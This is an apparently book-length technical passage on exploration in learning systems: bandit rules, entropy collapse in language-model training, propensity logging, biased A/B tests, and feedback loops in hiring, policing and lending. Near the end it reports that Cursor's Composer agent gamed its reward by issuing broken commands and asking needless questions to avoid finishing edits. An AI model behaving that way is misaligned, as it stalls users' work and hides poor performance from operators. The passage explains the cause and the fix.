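Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. The *entropy* $H$ is 0.69 when the policy splits its choices evenly between two actions and zero when it always picks the same one.

For A and B, the policy that maximizes $J$ picks A $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as often as B. With $\beta = 1$ it picks A only 52% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it picks A 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it picks B about once in 22,000 rounds. These proportions hold even when the system's estimates of both rates are exact. A UCB bonus shrinks as the system collects data, but the entropy bonus rewards randomness even when there is nothing left to learn. Developers have to lower $\beta$ to make the randomness fade.

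When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, usually before release, each action is choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. Training had raised the probability of whatever worked first, so the model tried fewer alternatives and had less chance of finding something better. This *entropy collapse* closely resembles lock-in. A model that has learned the right answer should also be more certain, so low entropy alone doesn't prove that something is wrong. It is more worrying when entropy falls early and the reward then stops improving.

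Besides the bonus, exploration depends on how much one update can change a token's probability, which training methods often limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. One remedy in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is therefore to relax the limit on increases, so that the probability of rare but successful tokens can rise more in each update.

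Too much entropy quickly damages language models. Grammar and context leave only one sensible choice for most tokens, and *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) warns that forcing high entropy on all of them can corrupt the whole response. Its method encourages entropy only for the 20% of tokens where it is already highest, since several continuations are reasonable there. The evidence for using an entropy bonus is mixed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers have achieved strong results both with and without one.

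### When reward needs a long sequence

Epsilon-greedy and the entropy bonus randomize one step at a time. This works badly when the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct steps. Suppose a robot gets a reward only if it makes twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row. Random choices succeed with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts.

Epsilon-greedy can be far worse than that. If the current policy prefers the wrong turn at every step and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the robot turns the right way only 2.5% of the time at each step, and the probability of twenty correct turns is about $10^{-32}$. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero reward, which provides no signal for improving the policy.

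*Directed exploration* steers the system towards what it hasn't tried. A common method counts how often the system has taken each action in each state and adds a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, as in UCB1. The system includes these bonuses when it plans, so it will take ten familiar steps to reach an action it hasn't tried.

If every wrong turn ends the attempt and the corridor never changes, each failed attempt rules out one wrong turn. On the next attempt, the robot goes back to the same place and turns the other way, so it reaches the goal within 21 attempts. Thompson sampling can achieve something similar if the system draws one complete model of the corridor for each attempt and follows the best plan for that model until the attempt ends. Drawing a new model at every step would bring back much of the aimless wandering.

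The improvement from a million attempts to 21 depends on the robot noticing its progress. If it learned only at the end whether all twenty turns were right, it would still have to search about a million combinations. Counting also works only if the system can tell which situations are essentially the same. A robot that treats every flicker on a television screen as a new state may keep watching the screen. If the unfamiliar states include the top of a staircase, a bonus for visiting them is dangerous unless the system also has limits on harm, which a later section covers.

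### Changing conditions

The rules so far are designed for success rates that stay fixed. In the earlier example, B's rate rises to 0.7 after 5,000 rounds. If a system using Thompson sampling has tried B 200 times by then, with 100 successes, those old results keep B's average low after the change. B needs about 200 more trials before its average reaches A's 0.60, and at first the system picks B only about once in 400 rounds.

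A *sliding window* solves this by ignoring all results older than a chosen number of rounds. *Discounting* makes old results count for less as they age. In Russo and colleagues' version for Thompson sampling, each action's distribution moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way back towards a starting distribution every round. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the evidence about an action loses 63% of its weight over 100 rounds without a trial. As the distribution widens, the value sampled for that action is more often the highest, so the system eventually tries it again.

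In their simulations of drifting success rates, the discounting version kept up reasonably well while ordinary Thompson sampling became less and less effective. However, the simulated rates drifted exactly as the algorithm assumed, and a real operator won't know the right $\gamma$. If the system forgets too quickly, it keeps using trials to relearn that A is better. As Russo and colleagues point out, the method works only if the rates change little in the time it takes to identify a good action. Telling A from B reliably takes a few hundred trials of each, so if their rates changed every hundred rounds, no window length would help much.

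### Delayed outcomes

The textbook versions also assume that each outcome arrives before the next choice, but a lender may wait years for an outcome. Suppose 1,000 cases come in before the system gets any new results for A and B. If the system updates its counts only when outcomes arrive, UCB1 chooses B for all 1,000, because B's score stays higher. Thompson sampling chooses B for about 260. UCB1 can easily be corrected by counting each trial as soon as it starts and updating the average only when the result arrives. B's bonus then shrinks immediately, and UCB1 chooses A again after about 48 cases.

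Delays also bias the averages when good and bad outcomes take different lengths of time. A default can happen within months, while full repayment takes years. If the lender counts only finished loans, a newly admitted group of borrowers will at first look worse than it is, and the system may stop lending to the group before the repayments come in. The lender can avoid this by judging every loan at the same age, for instance by whether the borrower is up to date on payments after twelve months. But it then has to wait a year for each loan's result, and a borrower who is up to date at that point can still default later.

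### Rare, very large losses

Expected regret is an average over many imaginary runs of a system, while a hospital or a bank usually gets only one. Fan and Glynn prove that any rule which reaches the Lai–Robbins bound has a small but surprisingly persistent chance of an enormous loss. For most rewards on a continuous scale, the probability of regret above a large value $x$ is roughly

$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

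so a loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. Success-or-failure outcomes are somewhat safer. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a probability proportional to about $1/x^{1.32}$, which makes a tenfold larger loss about 21 times less likely.

These losses usually begin the same way lock-in does, with bad luck for the better action, A. About $\ln T$ unusually poor early results are enough to make the system neglect A for most of the run. For the system to overrate B for just as long, B would need a number of lucky results proportional to $T$.

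The danger grows when the rule's assumptions are slightly wrong. Fan and Glynn consider a UCB rule designed for normally distributed rewards. If the true variance is twice what the designer assumed, average regret grows at nearly $\sqrt{T}$ or faster, instead of logarithmically. Large losses also become more likely when successes and failures come in streaks. In one example, the best action succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. With independent outcomes, the probability of losing more than a large amount $x$ falls as $1/x^{1.34}$. If the best action instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the probability falls only as $1/x^{0.58}$. Such streaks seem likely in practice, for example when a hospital treats several patients during the same outbreak.

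The remedy is more exploration. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying exploration by $1 + b$ makes the probability of a large loss of size $x$ fall at least as fast as $1/x^{1+b}$, but also multiplies average regret by $1 + b$. This is an argument for UCB1's large bonus. By their formulas, UCB1's average loss for A and B is about $20 \ln T$, or 276 successes at a million rounds instead of 68, but a loss ten times as large is at least 10,000 times less likely.

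Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no rule can both keep regret below every power of $T$ in all cases and make huge losses exponentially unlikely. They give up the first property in their own rule. Its bonus, $\sigma\sqrt{\eta T \ln T}/n$, starts much larger than UCB1's but shrinks faster as trials accumulate. With this rule, the probability of a loss proportional to $T$ falls exponentially with $\sqrt{T}$.

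This protection can lose many successes. One version of their rule alternates between two actions until their plausible ranges no longer overlap, then drops the worse one. With $\eta = 4$, the smallest value for which they prove their bound on average regret, it needs about 74,000 trials each of A and B in a run of a million rounds. That loses about 7,400 successes, three times as many as choosing at random in a constant 5% of rounds. Smaller values of $\eta$ lose fewer successes and still make huge losses exponentially unlikely.

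A company running thousands of small advertising campaigns can reasonably choose an exploration method by its average loss, because good and bad runs largely cancel out. Panda and Agrawal (2026) note in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* that one bad run in a clinical trial may give many patients an inferior treatment. A hospital has good reason to accept a higher average loss to make that less likely.

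### Matching the rule to the system

Operators can combine several of these methods, for instance by using Thompson sampling with a sliding window. The warning signs in the table are reasons to investigate, since most can also have other causes.

| Rule | When to use it | How too much shows | How too little shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Conditions are stable and trials need a fixed end | Trials continue after one option has clearly fallen behind | A repeat of the trial picks a different winner |
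| Epsilon-greedy | Trials are cheap and simplicity matters | Clearly bad options keep getting the same share of cases | Some options have too few trials for a fair comparison |
| UCB | Outcomes arrive quickly and there are few options | Options with long, poor records keep getting trials | An option disappears after a few bad results |
| Thompson sampling | Outcomes arrive late or in batches, and a sensible prior exists | Choices stay scattered after plenty of data | A confident prior keeps an option from getting trials |
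| Entropy bonus | A neural network chooses among actions in situations that rarely repeat | Behaviour stays erratic or responses become incoherent | Entropy falls early and reward stops improving |
| Directed exploration | Reward needs many correct steps and mistakes are harmless, as in a simulator | The system keeps seeking novelty that leads nowhere | The system repeats the same first steps and never reaches the reward |
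| Sliding window or discounting | Success rates drift slowly | Estimates swing although nothing has changed | Estimates lag behind recent results |

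## Recording decisions so that exploration can be judged

An operator can check for these warning signs only if the system has recorded its decisions properly. Good records also let the operator estimate how a different policy would have done on the same cases without deploying it. The records must include more than actions and results.

### What to record at each decision

Suppose a news site's software chooses which article to put at the top of each reader's page. It should record six things every time.

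| Field | On the news site | A common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The reader's location and past reading | Another program updates the reading history before anyone uses the record |
| Options | The articles available at that moment | Nobody can tell whether the system passed over an article or never had it |
| Action | The article the system chose | An editor overrides the choice, and the log shows only the editor's article |
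| Propensity | The probability of choosing that article, such as 0.05 | The number belongs to the system's choice, but the log pairs it with the editor's |
| Outcome | A click within ten minutes, or none | Articles that attract quick clicks look better than they are |
| Model version | The model that made the choice | Engineers can't reproduce a bad decision |

The *propensity* is the probability with which the system chose the action it took. The system has to record the propensity when it chooses, because the next update may change that probability.

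*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system designed around such records, Microsoft's Decision Service. Its designers, who had seen earlier one-off projects fail, made it a general tool for contextual bandit problems. It stored the context, action and propensity as it made each choice, then waited a fixed time for the outcome. On the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news site, every article got ten minutes, for the same reason that a lender should judge every loan at the same age.

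The team also measured how much logging errors distort performance estimates. They took a day of MSN records, introduced an error into the part used for training, and trained a policy on that part. Then they compared the policy's estimated performance on the training records with its estimated performance on clean ones. With correct records, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other. When the team imitated editors overriding 10% of the choices, the estimates differed by a factor of 3. They differed most, by a factor of 8.7, when the facts about the reader included the chosen action, which doesn't exist yet when a live system has to choose.

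### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a log contains 1,000 decisions. The system had a 0.05 probability of choosing action B each time. It chose B 50 times, and B succeeded in 20 of them. The operator wants to know how often B would have succeeded if the system had chosen it in all 1,000 cases.

*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each outcome of B by the propensity. Each success then counts as 1/0.05 = 20 successes, standing in for the cases where the system could have chosen B but didn't. The estimate is

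$$\frac{20 / 0.05}{1{,}000} = 0.40$$

In general, for a policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each context, the estimated average reward is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}\; r_t}{p_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the context, $a_t$ the action taken, $r_t$ the reward and $p_t$ the propensity. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if $\pi$ would have taken the same action and 0 if not. To see why this works, consider a single case in which B would earn reward $r$. With probability $p$ the system chooses B, and the case contributes $r/p$. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The expected contribution is $p \times r/p = r$, which is exactly what B would have earned. Propensities may change as the system learns, as long as the log holds the value that applied to each decision.

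In this example the operator could have got 0.40 by dividing 20 by 50, but weighting matters when propensities differ between cases. Suppose B is a football article, half of the 1,000 readers are fans, and 60% of fans would click on it but only 20% of the others. The system shows it to fans with probability 0.16 and to others with probability 0.04. Fans see it 80 times and click 48 times, while others see it 20 times and click 4 times. The raw click rate is 52%. The weighted estimate is (48/0.16 + 4/0.04)/1,000 = 0.40, which is the correct click rate for showing the article to everyone. The résumé study in the section on hiring uses the same kind of weighting.

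The log of a purely greedy system doesn't allow this calculation. If the system always chose A, B's propensity was zero and there are no outcomes of B to weight. If it chose B only for fans, the log doesn't show how other readers would have responded to B. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help. The operator can fit a model to the fans' responses and extrapolate to other readers, but the answer then depends on the model's assumptions about readers for whom the system never chose B.

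Some systems explore but leave logs that are hard to use. UCB1 always picks the action with the highest score, so its propensities are all zero or one. Thompson sampling randomizes, but it doesn't calculate the probability of its choice. The operator has to work that out separately, for instance by repeating the random draw thousands of times.

Occasionally a log from a greedy policy is enough, because one action reveals the results of the others. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before rebooting an unresponsive machine. Its records therefore showed what would have happened after any shorter wait, and Agarwal and colleagues used them to estimate that a better policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Once a system starts rebooting machines early, its records no longer show which of those machines would have recovered by themselves.

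### How the error grows

In the example, each decision contributes 20 to the sum with probability 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and otherwise contributes zero. The variance of one contribution is 20² × 0.02 − 0.40² = 7.84, so the standard error of the average is √(7.84/1,000), or about 0.09. B's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.57. If $v$ is the success rate and $p$ the propensity, the formula is

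$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{v/p - v^2}{N}}$$

| Propensity of B | Expected trials in 1,000 decisions | Standard error | Decisions needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.03 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.04 | 4,600 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.09 | 19,600 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.20 | 99,600 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 | about 1 million |

In the last row, one success counts as a thousand, so one lucky trial moves the estimate from 0 to 1. An operator who cuts exploration to save clicks therefore also loses much of the ability to evaluate alternatives.

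*Doubly robust estimation*, which Dudík, Langford and Li proposed for these problems in 2011, reduces the error by starting from a model's prediction for every case and using the weighted trials only to correct it. If a model predicts that B succeeds 35% of the time, the predicted number of successes in the 50 trials is 17.5, and there were 20. The correction is (2.5/0.05)/1,000 = 0.05, so the estimate is again 0.40, but its standard error falls to about 0.07. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are correct. If the propensity is zero, there are no trials with which to correct the model's prediction.

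Large catalogues make the problem much worse. The researcher Haruka Kiyohara, interviewed in *Improving the process for large-scale recommender systems* (Smith, 2026), describes recommenders that narrow as many as billions of items to a short list, then rank that list. The number of possible short lists grows exponentially with their length, so any particular list is extremely unlikely and learning signals based on whole lists are very noisy. In work at Meta, she and her colleagues reduce the noise by crediting only the items that earned the reward instead of everything on the list.

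### What Microsoft gained from its log

Such a log is attractive mainly because it can be reused. An A/B test gives each policy its own share of users, so testing twice as many policies takes about twice as many users. With weighting, one record counts towards every policy that would have made the same choice. Agarwal and colleagues give an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, and they cite an earlier calculation that evaluating a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests.

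The Decision Service explored a lot on the MSN homepage, choosing at random in 33% of cases. With 20 articles to choose from, that guarantees each one a propensity of only about 0.017. But the site had thousands of requests a second, so the service soon had many examples of even rare choices. In a two-week A/B test against the human editors' ordering, it increased clicks by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another with ten times the traffic.

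These results show that a learning system can beat editors while making many random choices, but not how much of the gain came from exploring, because no group had the same system without exploration. On another customer's advertising pages, revenue was 18% higher than with a bandit algorithm that also explored but ignored context, so the 18% measures the value of using context.

Estimates from a log also go out of date. A policy trained on one day of MSN data earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on the next day's data, and the day after that it earned 46% as many as a policy trained on that day's data. Weighting evaluates a fixed policy, but the benefit of exploration comes from the better policies that a system learns later. To measure that benefit, a company has to let systems learn and then compare them.

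### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

On most platforms, exploration can't be judged by giving half the users a system that explores and the other half one that doesn't, because both systems train on the same pool of data.

Suppose a test assigns half of 10,000 users to epsilon-greedy, with 5% random choices, and half to a greedy rule. Both rules choose between A and B, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and both learn from everyone's results. They therefore make the same choice except when epsilon-greedy picks at random. Once the data favour A, those random picks can only lose successes, about 12 among the 5,000 epsilon-greedy users. The greedy half benefits from the information without making any random picks. On its own, the greedy rule would lose at least 290 successes over 10,000 rounds, but the test can't detect this. It can measure only the successes lost to exploring, and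 chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 50 successes between the groups.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Bi, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google, reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative results.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that the problem goes beyond this example. When a greedy rule shares data with epsilon-greedy or a UCB rule, its regret stays below a constant instead of growing linearly, while the exploring rule's regret keeps growing. On average, the test therefore ranks the two rules in the wrong order. The ranking is correct when the worse system's fault is exploring too much. A company that relies on such tests will tend to notice excessive exploration and overlook a lack of it.

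Companies usually introduce a change by gradually giving the apparent winner more users, and Li and colleagues suggest using this rollout to check the test's result. If overall results get worse as the winner's share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong system. This can happen because a greedy rule does well when half the users still provide exploration data it can learn from, but badly when almost none do. The proofs assume a fixed set of options with fixed success rates, which is far simpler than a real recommender.

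There is some evidence of the same effect in live use. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call it *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They analysed a test on a large recommender in which some countries got extra recommendations of recently published content. In countries where the algorithm was unchanged, people also engaged more with recent content if their tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. Li and colleagues treat this as demonstrating the bias, but Brennan and colleagues note that their before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof of cause. Countries with similar tastes might have taken to the same new videos anyway.

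Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign as a test goes on. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. This is good evidence against assuming that every disappointing short test hides a long-term benefit. But if both groups train on pooled data, the bias is present in both week two and week eight, so agreement between early and late results doesn't rule it out.

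### Keeping the data apart

The direct solution is to stop the control group from learning from the explorers. Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of doing this, and Li and colleagues discuss a fourth, the switchback.

| Design | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each system trains only on its own users | Both have less data, which may hurt one system more |
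| User-corpus co-diverted | The company divides both users and items between the systems | Each system also has fewer items to recommend |
| Cluster-randomized | Whole groups, such as countries, get the same system | Data leaks between similar groups, and results are less precise |
| Switchback | Everyone gets one system, then the other | Effects carry over, and conditions change between periods |

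In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, ordinary tests sometimes overstated how often users accepted recommendations by almost tenfold. All three of their designs reduced the bias, and at the main settings dividing both users and items reduced it most. Clustering reduced it least, but didn't add a new bias by depriving the systems of data. The simulations had only 100 users and 1,000 items, so the ranking of the designs might not hold on a large platform.

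Training each system only on data from its own users can also make exploration look bad. If the exploring system gets 1% of users, it is compared with a system trained on 99 times as much data. To avoid this, the two systems can be given equally sized groups of users, with everyone else left out of the comparison.

Dividing the items as well as the users also helps to show how exploration affects a platform's *corpus*, the stock of items it can recommend. New items are especially prone to lock-in because they start with no record. If the company divides them between the systems, the control group can't benefit from items that the explorers help to establish. Bi and colleagues introduced experiment designs to measure the long-term value of exploration through its effect on the corpus.

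A larger stock of successful items doesn't necessarily make users happier, so the study also uses live experiments to connect corpus growth with users' long-term experience. According to Brennan and colleagues, earlier work that divided both users and items assumed that removing random parts of the catalogue reliably shows how the system behaves with more or less content. That seems reasonable for moderate changes, but the benefit to users is still inferred in two steps.

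### When the benefit stays with the user

Exploration can also provide information about an individual user. An ordinary A/B test has a better chance of detecting this benefit, because learning that one viewer likes gardening videos mostly helps that viewer.

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports live tests of this kind on a Google platform with billions of users. One version added an entropy bonus, which made recommendations more varied but didn't significantly increase users' enjoyment. Another quadrupled the training reward when a user enjoyed something on a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week. Over six weeks, this significantly raised enjoyment, and users came back on more days. They also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap grew over time.

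The difference between the two versions suggests that variety helps when it leads to something the user likes. If both groups trained on pooled data, though, the test could have missed some of the entropy bonus's benefits. A further version, which also marked past discoveries in each user's history, moved more people from occasional to regular use. That test ran for only two weeks, and the company defined regular use by activity over two weeks, so the change may not have lasted. The study presents its main live results as graphs, and commercial platforms have little reason to publish failed tests.

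The second version would have looked like a mistake in an offline test. On stored records, its accuracy score fell from 0.070 to 0.063. Those records mostly contained users' reactions to earlier systems' recommendations, so they were a poor guide to new interests.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave a random group of users extra recommendations for videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

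Luo and colleagues explain this as *forced exploration*. In their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and lock-in had preserved the mistake. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, although changes in what the system recommended afterwards support it. By the platform's usual measure, exploration had corrected a mistake. A company that judges exploration by time spent would therefore have recorded the campaign as a success, even though its purpose was to get people to sleep.

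### Language models retrained on live use

Some language-model products now learn from their users within hours. The code-editor company Cursor described its method in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

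In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Like other neural-network policies, the model chooses partly at random, and its training method needs results from the current version. Chen and colleagues' recommender gets around a similar requirement by weighting old records with propensities, whereas Cursor keeps collecting new ones. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step.

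The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This is an improvement for programmers if the comparison is fair, but Jackson and colleagues don't describe how they made the comparison, and they compare the new model only with its predecessor. The figures show that a company can retrain a widely used model several times a day and end up with a better product, but not whether exploration was responsible or whether slower retraining on the same data would have worked as well.

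Tab also has one-sided feedback. When it shows nothing, there is no data on whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If it wrongly stops making suggestions in some situation, such as an unusual programming language, only random variation can correct the mistake. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the model makes suggestions that it predicts users will reject, so outsiders can't judge how well it would recover from such a mistake.

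Cursor also retrains Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, and releases a new version every five hours. A summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, reports modest gains, with the agent's edits surviving 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. According to the summary, Composer also learned to exploit the scoring, sometimes by issuing broken commands to avoid a negative reward and sometimes by asking unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. Designers encourage this behavior if they score missing outcomes as zero and bad outcomes below zero, because the agent then scores higher by not finishing than by finishing badly. The Decision Service also recorded zero when no response arrived, which was harmless for clicks because zero was the worst possible score. Where rewards can be negative, the log should mark unfinished tasks separately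 so that the operator can see whether they are becoming more common.

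## Finding groups the system has stopped learning about

Missing outcomes do the most damage when nearly all of them belong to one group of people. Suppose an employer's software estimates the success rate of each of several colleges from past hires, and accepts a college's graduates only if the estimate is at least 50%. At two of the colleges, 60% of graduates succeed in the job. The software has records of five past hires from the first and 20 from the second. It will reject graduates of the first if two or fewer of the five succeeded, which has probability 0.32, and graduates of the second if nine or fewer of the 20 succeeded, which has probability 0.13.

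The college with fewer records therefore faces more than twice the risk, even though every record is accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced. It may have few records because it is small or new, or because the employer used to avoid it.

These figures cover only the first decision. A college that starts above 50% can still fall below it after some bad hires. If the software updates after every hire, the probability that it eventually shuts the college out is 0.53 with five initial records and 0.29 with 20.

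The software eventually corrects the mistake of accepting a bad college, but not the mistake of rejecting a good one. At a third college, only 40% of graduates succeed. With five past hires, the software wrongly accepts its graduates with the same probability, 0.32. It then hires more of them, and after about 13 more hires on average, enough have failed that it drops the college.

Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes learners more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

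Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the idea to first impressions. A bad impression makes people avoid someone, so it lasts longer than a good one. People who meet anyway, such as office colleagues, get more chances to change their minds. People can therefore form worse impressions of outsiders simply because they meet them less often. Software that learns only about the people it selects gets no further information about those it rejects unless somebody arranges for it.

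### Accepting a few is not enough

An employer can stay biased against a group it rates lower even if it still hires some people from that group. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires a few from university B when too few A graduates accept its offers. He proves that a bias remains whenever a worse first impression leads to a smaller later sample.

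In his example, an option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner sees two results, then collects ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten more results dilute a good start much more than one more result dilutes a bad start. If the first two results average +1, the expected final average is 1/6, and if they average −1, it is −2/3.

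The bias fades as the samples grow, but until then even careful statistics don't entirely remove it. Denrell shows that when results are normally distributed, more than half of learners who start from a correct prior and update by Bayes' rule end up with estimates below the prior average. Their estimates are right on average only because a smaller number of learners overestimate by more. An operator should therefore suspect that a low estimate for a rarely chosen group is somewhat too low, even if the system has never stopped choosing that group.

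### People do this too

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths) tests whether exploration can produce stereotypes about groups that don't differ. The paper begins with simulations in which a learner using Thompson sampling chose 40 times among four groups. Every group helped the learner 90% of the time, and the learner started with no preference. Across 50 simulations, the learner tended to settle on one group and rate it above the others. One successful meeting raises the learner's estimate of how often a group helps from 1/2 to 2/3, while its estimates for untried groups stay at 1/2, so it is likely to return to the group it has tried. Part of the gap in ratings comes from the starting estimate of 1/2, which is far below the true 90%.

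They then ran two online experiments with 2,404 people in total. Participants visited a fictional city with four invented groups and, over 40 rounds, earned a cent whenever someone they worked with helped their business. In the first experiment's main comparison, every group again helped 90% of the time. On average, participants who chose their own partners worked with their favourite group 22 times and their least favourite five times. Others worked with ten people from each group, in random order.

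| Participants in the first experiment | Average estimate for each person's highest- to lowest-rated group |
|---|---|
| Chose their own partners | 86%, 67%, 57%, 42% |
| Met randomly assigned partners | 93%, 88%, 83%, 76% |

Estimates sorted from highest to lowest will always show some spread, so the difference between the rows matters more than the spread within either one. The second experiment, with 2,005 people, found a smaller difference. The standard deviation of a participant's four estimates averaged 12.9 points among those who chose their partners and 8.8 among those who met partners at random, compared with 18.0 and 6.6 in the first experiment. The effect therefore seems real, but it is probably smaller than the first experiment suggested.

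The second experiment also included people who only watched another participant's choices and results. Their impressions were at least as unequal, with an average standard deviation of 14.3 points. This suggests that the uneven sample causes the bias, even in people who don't make the choices themselves.

Every choice in this game has the same expected reward, so regret is zero no matter how unfair the impressions become. An operator who monitors only regret would miss the problem.

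Bai and colleagues point out that chance determines which group each person favours, so their experiments can explain how one person forms a baseless stereotype but not why a whole society shares it. Software could make a chance preference more widespread, because many employers may use the same model.

### Patrols that find what they look for

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn that holds red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

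Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, so the software never learns that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model ends up sending every patrol to B. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to send patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B only 52% of them. The model sends too many patrols to B because the number of balls added for B depends on both B's crime rate and how often the officer goes there.

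Unlike in the college example, an overestimate here doesn't correct itself. Hiring more people from an overrated college brings down its average, but sending more patrols to an overrated neighbourhood increases its count of incidents. The mistake also harms a different group, the people the system selects too often.

The result for 10% and 11% describes what happens in the limit. If A and B started with the same large number of balls, A's count would have to grow by a factor of more than three billion before B got 90% of patrols. No city would reach that point. The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

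To test more realistic conditions, Ensign and colleagues used incident records and estimates of drug use to compare the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Patrols allocated in proportion to estimated drug use would have gone to the top area 56.7% of the time. In a simulated urn where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the top area ended up with all the balls. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

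One way to correct for uneven policing is to discard some of the incidents that patrols discover. If police go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, the records kept from A and B are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are both 0.09, so the extra visits no longer inflate A's share. Inverse propensity weighting makes the same correction by weighting records differently instead of discarding them.

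The researchers also tested the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulations of one year each. With the correction, the share of patrols still fluctuated, but around the correct value, instead of varying wildly from run to run.

The Oakland records were real, but the researchers simulated the patrols and the crimes those patrols discovered. Ensign and colleagues write that earlier work had shown the problem empirically, but that work, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, was also a simulation of Oakland. These studies show that the software's design can produce a runaway loop, but they don't show whether or how often this has happened in a real police department.

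### Exploring just below the cut-off

Even in a group it knows well, a lender learns nothing about the applicants below its cut-off.

*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) proves that, in its model, a lender that learns only from accepted applicants overestimates the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers. Suppose good borrowers' scores are spread evenly between 500 and 700, and the cut-off is 600. The good borrowers the lender sees average 650, while all good borrowers average 600. If the lender takes 650 as typical, it may raise the cut-off and see even fewer of the lower-scoring good borrowers.

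The proposed remedy, *bounded exploration*, accepts everyone above the cut-off, accepts each applicant in a band just below it with a small probability, and rejects everyone below the band. When the lender updates its estimates, it includes each record from above the cut-off with the same small probability, so that these records don't swamp those from the band.

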